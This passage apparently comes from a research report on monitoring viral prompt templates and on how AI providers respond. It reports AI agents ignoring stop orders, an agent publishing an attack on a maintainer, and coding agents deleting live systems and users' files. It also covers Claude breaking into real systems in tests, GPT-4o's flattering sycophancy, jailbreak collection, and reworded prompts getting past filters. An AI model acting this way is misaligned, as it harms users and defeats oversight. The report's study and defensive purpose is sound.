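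In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations that suggest suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

These categories are much closer to the harms that a prompt monitor should look for. But OpenAI gave only one estimate for each, so outsiders couldn't see whether any of them was rising. A template that led another 20,000 people to show signs of attachment would raise the attachment figure only from 0.15 to 0.1525 percent. But if 2 million people sent a fake goodbye as a joke and the classifier counted them all as attached to ChatGPT, the figure would rise to 0.4 percent and look like a sudden, widespread rise in loneliness.

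Microsoft's report comes closest to showing trends because it tracks use by hour and day. People asked more about programming on weekdays and about games at weekends, and conversations about relationships rose around Valentine's Day. A report like this can therefore show a burst that lasts a few days if it has a distinct subject. But the sample averages about 137,000 conversations a day, so a template used in one conversation in 100,000 would appear in it only once or twice a day.

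A harmful template might be easiest to spot in Sharma and colleagues' study, because its categories are so narrow. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, made up about one conversation in 1,300, or roughly 1,140 in the whole sample. The template in the earlier sampling example would account for about 60 conversations in a sample as large as the study's. If Claude confirmed a delusion in all 60, severe cases would rise by about 5 percent, but if it did so in one of every 20, the three extra cases would be too few to notice.

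Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe risk had grown. They couldn't say why. Claude may have changed, or its users, or the kind of person who leaves a rating. A provider can investigate by replaying old conversations, but someone who has only the published results can't.

The Economic Index is a poor place to look for a new template, because most templates would fit under a task that the Index already tracks. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that almost every task in its sample had appeared in an earlier sample. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai traffic in February. An average top-ten task would therefore account for about 19,000 conversations in a sample of a million, and 40 copies of a template would raise that count by 0.2 percent.

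The latest edition, from June, shows how much detail is lost between a provider's own figures and the public ones. Anthropic (2026) now samples enough conversations to follow use hour by hour, but releases the results as monthly totals. If a template took up 2 percent of traffic for six hours, it would account for 0.5 percent of that day's conversations and less than 0.02 percent of the month's. Readers of the monthly totals would miss a spike that Anthropic might well see. The Index's website invites visitors to see which topics are trending where they live, but in mid-November its last listed update was still 26 June.

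Anthropic also surveyed users for the June edition. According to Enterprise DNA, Anthropic matched the answers of about 9,700 people with up to 20 of each person's recent sessions. The survey was about work, but a provider could use a similar one to ask people where they had found a prompt, which the provider's records don't show.

None of these companies was trying to detect prompt trends. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses labs publish often address questions the labs chose themselves. Researchers can use public collections of chats, such as WildChat, to study their own questions, but they can't use them to study a prompt template that appeared after the chats were collected.

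### Prompts collected from online communities

Outsiders can also look for templates where people share them. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and specialist security forums for prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards, then tests those prompts on several models. A program searches for posts containing any of 127 terms connected with attacks on AI models, and a language model then filters the results for relevance.

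Between January and May 2025, the system collected 352 candidates. After the researchers dropped files they couldn't process and merged prompts with very similar embeddings, 198 remained. Discord supplied 43 percent of the prompts, Reddit 31 percent, GitHub 18 percent and the security forums 8 percent. X apparently supplied none, since those shares add up to 100 percent.

The researchers altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the results to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models gave a harmful answer 2.0 percent of the time, with rates from 0.6 percent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. They refused 52.9 percent of the time, and another 44.9 percent of answers were ambiguous or complied only in part.

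It is hard to tell from the 2 percent figure how dangerous the shared prompts were. The figure is an average over altered versions, many of which may never have been posted, and people need only one version that works. It also depends on how the researchers treated the ambiguous answers. If a tenth of those were harmful, the overall rate would be about 6.5 percent. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't carry over to current models.

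Gasmi and colleagues designed PrompTrend to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but their published results are a single snapshot. They don't show how fast any prompt spread, or whether the system found it before the companies did. The system also scores how widely a community has adopted a prompt, but it bases this score on engagement with posts, which is as poor a guide to actual use as view counts are.

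PrompTrend's search terms limit it to deliberate attacks. People who shared the fake goodbye weren't trying to defeat a safeguard, so they had no reason to use those terms. PrompTrend would almost certainly have missed it, along with most other innocent prompts that expose a fault.

### Incidents collected from posts on X

An innocent prompt can still produce an answer strange enough for someone to post. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched for such answers rather than for prompts. They were looking for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counted related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

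The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a problem or a strong reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950. A cheap model removed about 95 percent of these, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post out of 9 for how clearly it showed scheming or something like it, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

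Most of the 698 incidents were fairly minor or uncertain. Of these, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about whether the post is credible. In the only incident to score 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live systems, including 2.5 years of student submissions.

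The researchers tested Opus's scoring on 52 posts that two people had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Opus's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.70. The test is small, but it suggests that Opus was about as reliable as a person. Fake screenshots are a separate risk because Opus couldn't check whether a screenshot was real, though it had instructions to mark down implausible posts.

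The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The rise might only reflect more people posting about AI misbehaviour, so the researchers compared it with two measures of public attention.

| Posts on X | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

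The number of incidents per post that passed the screening nearly tripled. This is good evidence that something besides the volume of discussion had changed, because if attention alone had caused the rise, incidents should have grown about as much as the other posts did.

Greater attention could still explain the rise in reported incidents, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge. People may have started posting better evidence, such as a full log instead of a complaint, and then more of their posts would have scored 5 even if the models behaved exactly as before. Use of agents probably grew as well. If people ran agents five times as much in the last month as in the first, that alone could explain a fivefold rise in incidents. To settle this, someone would have to divide the incidents by the number of agent sessions, which only the companies know.

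The method would need some changes to catch a prompt trend. The first screening rates jokes and memes as low risk, so it would probably have thrown out the fake goodbye. Merging duplicates is the right way to count incidents, but it could hide a template. The program can merge posts up to 60 days apart if they concern the same product and kind of action and have similar enough wording, so a thousand people's similar replies to one template could end up as a single incident. A trend monitor would instead record the number of posts in each merged group and track how fast it grew.

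### How posts compare with private records

Unlike a provider's own records, public posts cover every company's models, so an outsider can see a template move from one chatbot to another. They can also reveal failures that providers have no record of, such as those in open-weight models run on private machines or in customer conversations that the provider doesn't keep.

Public posts can also reveal problems quickly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think a system monitoring posts live could detect a signal within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days for reporting a serious incident. But their study examined five months of past posts, so they haven't shown that a live system would raise useful alarms that quickly.

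The main weakness of public posts is that they can't be used to estimate how often a model fails. Suppose a template draws 10,000 replies, and 100 of them are bad. If people post one in ten of the bad replies and one in 500 of the good ones, about 10 bad replies and 20 good ones will appear online. A third of the posted replies will be bad, compared with 1 percent of all replies. An outsider can get a better estimate by sending the template to the model many times, as Gasmi and colleagues did with theirs, but those replies won't reflect a real user's chat history.

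Posts also miss most private harm. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide are unlikely to post the conversation, and people whose delusions a chatbot has confirmed may not think anything went wrong. Journalists could quote Austin Gordon's messages because of a lawsuit over Gordon's death. Most chatbots answer in private, but harm is easier to count when a model posts its output publicly, as Grok did with edited photographs on X.

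For a provider, public posts are probably most useful as a source of leads. A screenshot can show the wording of a prompt template when only a few dozen people have used it, too few to form a cluster. Unlike outsiders who find the same screenshot, the provider can then search all its records for that wording, count the accounts that used it and grade the model's answers.

### What outsiders can verify about a provider's monitoring

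A company can say that it monitors its models without letting anyone check how well it does so. One of the few outside assessments came in October 2026, when METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Claude models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

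The reviewers read an internal version of the risk report, with examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is their most useful finding for outsiders, because anyone who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detail about monitoring of the company's internal use of its own models. The review is therefore only weak, indirect evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a template spreading among its users.

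Outsiders sometimes learn from the company itself that its monitoring has failed. A blog post on the same risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise a past assessment of chemical and biological risk.

A request from outside can also reveal a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company reported three cases in July, but its search had missed some of the records, and it found a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company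 found no others as serious as these four cases. The records were mostly from tests and training, not users' chats, but their number is close to the 500 million weekly conversations in the earlier example, so a large provider could plausibly scan all its traffic for a known problem.

METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). But giving a reviewer better access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because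 that evidence could help other AI developers.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A company's general statement that it monitors for harmful use is hard to test. A testable claim about a prompt monitor would include the share of traffic it covers, the number of accounts at which it raises an alarm, and its usual lead time. An auditor could then have a few hundred test accounts start sending a harmless new template, without telling the monitoring team, and measure how long the alarm takes.

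## Choosing which trends to review first and how to respond

A monitor may raise more alarms in a day than a provider's staff can investigate, so the staff need to decide which trends to review first. They also need to know which fixes they can make quickly. Social media companies have had the same problem with posts for years, but their experience is only indirect evidence because they mainly review what people publish, while a provider has to review what its own model writes.

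### How social platforms set priorities

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides which posts its staff should review first based on how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were minor or clearly broke no rule. Meta doesn't publish the weight it gives each factor or how much harm this change has prevented.

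Early review matters because most people see a post soon after it appears. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* cites research on X's community notes, which are corrections that users write. A note takes 15 hours on average to appear, and by then the post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience. A prompt template may keep spreading for longer than a post, but if its use doubles every 12 hours, a 15-hour delay means about 2.4 times as many people are using it when the review starts.

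TikTok has a tool that is closer to a prompt monitor. It alerts safety staff when content that breaks the rules suddenly increases under a hashtag (Evans, 2021, *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok*). People mostly use #FoodChallenge to share recipes, so a rise in its popularity means little, but a rise in rule-breaking videos under it is a reason to look for the cause. A provider could likewise track how many bad answers each template gets, as well as how many people use it. Evans doesn't report how often the alerts are right.

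TikTok also surveyed more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. When teenagers described an online challenge they had recently seen, 48 percent called it safe, 32 percent thought it had some risk but was still safe, 14 percent called it dangerous and 3 percent very dangerous. Only 0.3 percent said they had taken part in a very dangerous one, but that would be 30,000 people among 10 million teenagers. These figures rest on teenagers' own judgments, and TikTok paid for the research.

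The research also covered hoaxes, such as false stories about a "game" that makes children hurt themselves. These spread largely through warnings from people trying to help. Of the teenagers who had seen such a hoax, 31 percent reported a negative effect, and 63 percent of those, or about one in five of all who had seen one, said it had affected their mental health. TikTok responded by removing alarmist warnings as well as the hoaxes, but still allowed posts that calm people down or correct the story.

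Before ranking a trend, a provider should check whether the growth comes from many people or from one operator with many accounts. People who join a trend usually have unrelated conversations in their accounts as well. Scripted accounts are more likely to be new, to send identical text at regular intervals and to do little else. None of these signs is conclusive, since real people also paste prompts unchanged from news articles. If the trend is a coordinated campaign, removing the accounts may end it. Ordinary users will keep sending the prompts until they lose interest, so the provider has to improve the model's answers.

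### A ranking rule

A provider could use Meta's three factors and add a fourth, whether anyone can undo the harm:

priority = expected uses × failure rate × severity × irreversibility

Expected uses are the number of uses expected in the next week if the provider does nothing. The failure rate comes from a graded sample. Severity is the number of minor failures that the provider considers as bad as one failure of this kind. Irreversibility ranges from 1, if the user can easily undo the harm, to 5, if nobody can.

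In one invented trend, people ask a chatbot to mock their dating profiles, and 0.5 percent of the replies are cruel enough to break the provider's standards. In another, people ask a coding agent to free up space on their computers, and in 2 percent of cases it deletes files that have no backup. People made the second request only 300 times today, but the daily number is doubling every two days. At that rate, they would make it about 10,600 times over the next week.

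| | Mocking dating profiles | Freeing up space |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uses in the next week | 2,000,000 | 10,600 |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected failures | 10,000 | 212 |
| Severity | 1 | 20 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 5 |
| Priority | 10,000 | 21,200 |

The provider should look at the deleted files first, although that template has less than 1 percent of the other's expected uses. This order depends on a forecast and two judgments. If the second template stayed at 300 uses a day, its priority would be only 4,200. If the provider considered a case of deleted files only five times as bad as a cruel joke, the template's priority would be 5,300. The provider should therefore try a range of forecasts and update the ranking every day. It should also review some trends immediately whatever their score, such as one that could get someone killed.

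Any ranking can leave the cases at the bottom waiting forever. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, described one such case, a Facebook post that Meta had wrongly removed. The user appealed, but a second reviewer upheld the removal, and the post went into a queue meant for catching such mistakes. Nobody looked at it there because it had a low priority and Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for that queue. Meta restored the post only after the Board chose to examine the case. A provider could reduce this risk by reserving some review time for a random selection of low-ranked trends, including some in less common languages.

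### When to watch more closely

A provider often knows in advance when risks will be higher. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic's tests might have missed some risks, so the company used Claude to find conversations in which the model did this and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Staff used the results to improve safety measures, understand possible harms and act against accounts that had broken the rules.

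Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to search political conversations. When a cluster looked worrying, staff often ran Clio again for more detail, then read a limited number of conversations if necessary. This order is sensible because it limits how many private conversations anyone reads. But Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many problems these searches found that Anthropic would otherwise have missed, or how quickly it found them.

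Monitoring one feature more closely can be cheap. Suppose a new feature appears in 0.5 percent of 500 million weekly conversations. At Clio's 2024 price, running Clio on all 2.5 million would cost about $1,220 a week. The provider would then see every copy of a template that used the feature, rather than one in 500. Clio's map of clusters can also show growth rates and safety classifier scores, which helps an analyst find clusters that are both growing quickly and often flagged.

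The provider can't schedule extra monitoring for a viral video. It could lower its alarm threshold for a few days when a prompt template appears in the news, though this would cause more false alarms.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed a fault in a GPT-4o update before launch but removed it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

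Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares the results. But some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

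OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train this update. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. The A/B test and the training therefore had the same weakness of favouring answers that pleased people.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend it watched how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users got a partial fix about three days after the release began, and a full one after about five.

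This is good evidence of how quickly a provider can respond, but weak evidence about prompt trends, because the fault appeared in many kinds of conversation. If it had affected only one template with 20,000 users, far fewer people would have complained, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the numbers looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address what went wrong, but they didn't prevent every similar problem. For example, answers that encourage emotional reliance later became more common with GPT-5.4.

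### Choosing a fix

The best response depends on the cause, but the provider may have to act before it knows the cause. It can act on weaker evidence if the response is easy to reverse. For example, it could change the system prompt tonight and undo the change tomorrow if it proves unnecessary.

**Changing the system prompt** can take only a few hours. But the new instruction applies to every conversation, so telling the model to be less emotional when users leave could also make it colder to someone who is grieving. The model may not always follow the instruction, and the change may not reach other companies' apps, which often give the model their own instructions.

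**Updating a safety classifier** can take hours or days, depending on whether the provider only adds examples or has to retrain the classifier. This suits prompts that ask for something harmful, but not the fake goodbye, because there is nothing wrong with telling a chatbot that you're leaving. The provider could instead use a classifier to check the replies and have the model rewrite any that press the user to stay. Checking replies adds a delay, and is harder when the app shows each word as the model writes it.

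**Restricting a feature** can also be quick, as when X limited Grok's image editing. It works even if the provider doesn't know every version of the template, but people who use the feature harmlessly lose it too.

**Rolling back the model** took OpenAI about a day. A rollback removes only the faults that the new version introduced, and users also lose that version's improvements.

**Retraining** can remove the underlying weakness, but it usually takes weeks or months and may create new faults. The GPT-4o update was also meant to improve the model. A fix can also come too late for the next model, as OpenAI found with goblins.

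**Adding the template to future tests** can stop the fault from returning unnoticed, though it doesn't help current users. The tests should include many rewordings, or the model may end up handling the original wording but still failing on the versions people send.

A provider will often combine several of these. For the template that leads an agent to delete files, the provider could first make the agent ask permission before any deletion, then train the agent to check for backups, and then add the template to the provider's tests. Asking permission would annoy some users, but much less than losing their files would.

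### Blocked prompts come back in new wording

When a provider blocks a prompt that people use to get forbidden content, some of them will reword it and try again. They share the versions that work, which thousands of people can then copy, so most prompts in the next wave get past the block. If a filter has a 95 percent chance of stopping each rewording, independently of the others, and people try 50 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

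*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a provider could adapt its defences after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. The researchers used six known ways of defeating safeguards and three models, including GPT-4o. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind of attack, and five defences used these together with harmless prompts. The researchers then tested the defences against new attacks of the same kinds and against versions altered to simulate people adapting to the defence.

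The best defence was a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model, which the researchers trained further on the imitations. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6 percent and of altered versions by 93.6 percent. A filter that looked for patterns in the text reduced the success of unaltered attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse on altered ones.

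Writing more imitations helped the best defence a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. All five defences made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests. The increase was minimal for the best one, though Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because its filter was trained on harmless prompts from the same collection used to test it.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only the step after a provider has found an attack. The study assumes that the provider can recognise a successful attack afterwards, which requires the monitoring and grading steps to work. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas real users can keep trying new versions until one works. The results also come from deliberate attacks on 2024 models, not from innocent prompts that expose a fault.

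Some later defences avoid retraining. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that stores a few examples of safe behaviour for each reported attack and shows the model the ones most relevant to each new prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses a database of known attacks in a similar way and lets the provider choose how much usefulness to give up for safety. Such a system should be quick to update, and the provider can delete an example that causes trouble.

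One mistaken entry in a list of blocked content can cause many wrong blocks, because the system blocks every match. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that it removes automatically. Its Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess an item when users often win appeals against its removal, and was concerned that Meta didn't measure the banks' accuracy for each policy. A provider could follow the same advice by letting people report wrongly blocked prompts and rechecking each block after a few weeks.

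The Board has also recommended a separate fact-checking queue for content similar to what fact-checkers have already examined, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. A provider could likewise send new versions of a known template to the staff who handled the original, since they already know which fault to look for.

### Acting against accounts

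A model fix affects every user slightly, but a banned user can lose years of conversations, so a cluster alone isn't enough evidence for a ban. If a provider automatically banned 5,000 accounts because each had one conversation in a suspicious cluster, and 3 percent of those conversations didn't belong there, as in the tests of Clio, about 150 of the accounts might have nothing to do with the template. Others might belong to researchers, journalists or people who tried a prompt once out of curiosity.

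Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters only as leads that need further checks. Meta is using AI for more of its enforcement, but people still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

An appeal comes after the user has lost access, and the Urdu case shows that it can fail. A Board decision in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights cases, distinguishes Meta's system for correcting mistakes after it acts from another system meant to prevent them. A provider needs both kinds of system for account bans. If waiting could cause serious harm, the provider could limit what an account can do until a person has reviewed the case.

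### When the law requires a report

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

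The two laws define an incident in almost the same words. Most viral prompts would not qualify.

| Type of incident | Could a viral prompt cause it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury | Very unlikely, because an ordinary chat gives no access to the weights |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Only in an extreme case |
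| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Possibly, if the prompt spreads among AI agents |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk | Possibly, even if nobody is hurt |

A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

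The fake goodbye clearly falls outside these definitions. A template that led many people to harm themselves would probably fall outside them too, because the harm would come from separate conversations, and encouraging self-harm isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. A template that drew weapons instructions from a model wouldn't count until someone used the instructions to cause harm on that scale. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some types of incident to those that result in actual harm.

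Both laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline doesn't apply to every dangerous answer, because some won't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the developer has finished investigating. It starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A provider should therefore record when staff first saw an alarm and what they knew at each stage. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

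Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to California's online form for this. Public reports could help if users notice a serious problem before the provider does, though they would rarely have evidence that it meets the definition.

### Warning other companies and the public

These reports are unlikely to warn other AI companies in time. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests and require the states to publish only annual, anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law requires a developer to tell its competitors about a dangerous template.

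A private warning to other providers would be more useful, because people often try the same prompt on several chatbots. The first provider to find a fault could send the others the template's wording, the kind of bad answer it produces and the date it began to spread, without sharing anyone's conversations or account details. Each company could then test the template on its own model before many of its users had tried it. Companies may hesitate because a warning reveals a weakness in their product and, if leaked, could help the template spread.

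A public warning about a harmful prompt can spread it further. TikTok's *Online challenges* advises people not to pass on warnings about dangerous challenges, because the warnings reach more people and may include details of how to do something harmful. Hilton's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges* recommends looking for ways to report on such content without adding to the harm. To follow this advice, a provider would usually describe the fault without quoting the prompt, and wait until the fault is fixed before publishing the warning.

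Waiting would be wrong if people needed to protect themselves. In the invented case of the deleted files, the provider should immediately tell users to back up their data before letting the agent clean up their computers. It could send the warning directly to the accounts that had used the template, to reach the people at risk without advertising the prompt to everyone else.

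## The Grok image-editing trend of 2025 and 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can mention it in a reply and ask it to alter a picture, and the result appears in the same thread. Around New Year 2026, people used it on a huge scale to undress or sexualise women and children in photographs. The requests and images were public, so outsiders could count them, and the case allows a rough test of every step from the first copied prompt to the provider's response.

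### Warnings and timeline

In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users were publicly asking Grok to undress people, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In August, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity but didn't work on real photographs that users uploaded. In Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups warned that xAI could drop this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". One of the fifteen, the Midas Project, says it also warned xAI that August, according to Deepfake Watch's *The Great Undressing*.

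Decode's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* cites a CNN report that Musk complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator a few weeks before the trend. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photographs |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
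| 4 January 2026 | X says it will act against illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces a ban on showing real people in revealing clothes |

Some sources date the limit to 9 January, perhaps because of time zones. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. After the later ban, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

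### What the counts measured

Conger and colleagues took their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about 14 times as many. These totals cover all images, including harmless ones.

To estimate how many were sexualised, the Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women and the other judged whether they were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41 percent were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million among all the images from the nine days.

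The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which gives a scaled-up estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

The Center's estimate of 3 million is higher than the estimate of 1.8 million mainly because the Center also counted men and children. It also covered two more days and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, because with a sample this large it is only about 31,000 images either way. For women alone, Conger and colleagues say both estimates come to at least 1.8 million. Neither estimate shows how many people had consented. The Center couldn't determine that, or whether the original photographs were already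 sexualised, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours in the week of 5 January. Bloomberg first reported the figure in an article that Bloomberg Law also carries, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh's rate equals about 161,000 images a day, well below the Center's average of 273,000. Oh may have used a stricter standard or measured a quieter day.

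Press reports also give a peak of 199,612 requests on 2 January, including any that Grok did not fulfil. That is less than half the average number of images that Grok posted each day, so it probably covers only requests with certain wording.

| What was counted | Period | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 22 to 30 December | 311,762 | 35,000 |
| All images | 31 December to 8 January | over 4.4 million | 490,000 |
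| Sexualised images of women (Times) | 31 December to 8 January | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Sexualised images of anyone (the Center) | 29 December to 8 January | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Suggestive or nudifying images (Oh) | 24 hours in early January | about 161,000 | 161,000 |
| Requests (press reports) | 2 January | 199,612 | 199,612 |

The Center's figure for children is much less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Chance alone makes a count like this vary by about √101, or 10, so the 95 percent margin is about 20 either way. The scaled-up total was 4.62 million images, so each one in the sample stands for

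4,620,000 ÷ 20,000 = 231 images

The estimate is therefore about 23,300, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range accounts only for chance, not for any ages the Center may have misjudged.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found fewer such images in a separate analysis of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. An AI model picked out images of people who looked 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. The difference between 30 and 101 is too large to be chance, but the two studies covered different days and used different definitions.

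Some of these figures changed as people repeated them. A Vanguardia headline, listed in OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*, attributes a figure of up to 4.4 million sexualised images to the Times, but that was the Times's total for images of every kind. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The original figure was a central estimate, so the true number could be lower. It also included children in swimwear, and some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

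Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a rate of 190 a minute. That rate is the Center's estimate of three million images divided by the length of the period, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Repeated wording

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, collected requests to Grok between 10:59 and 11:59 on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* analyses 1,625 of them, 1,168 about images of women and 457 about images of men. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR concludes that X could have blocked key phrases quickly without much effect on people who wanted other kinds of pictures.

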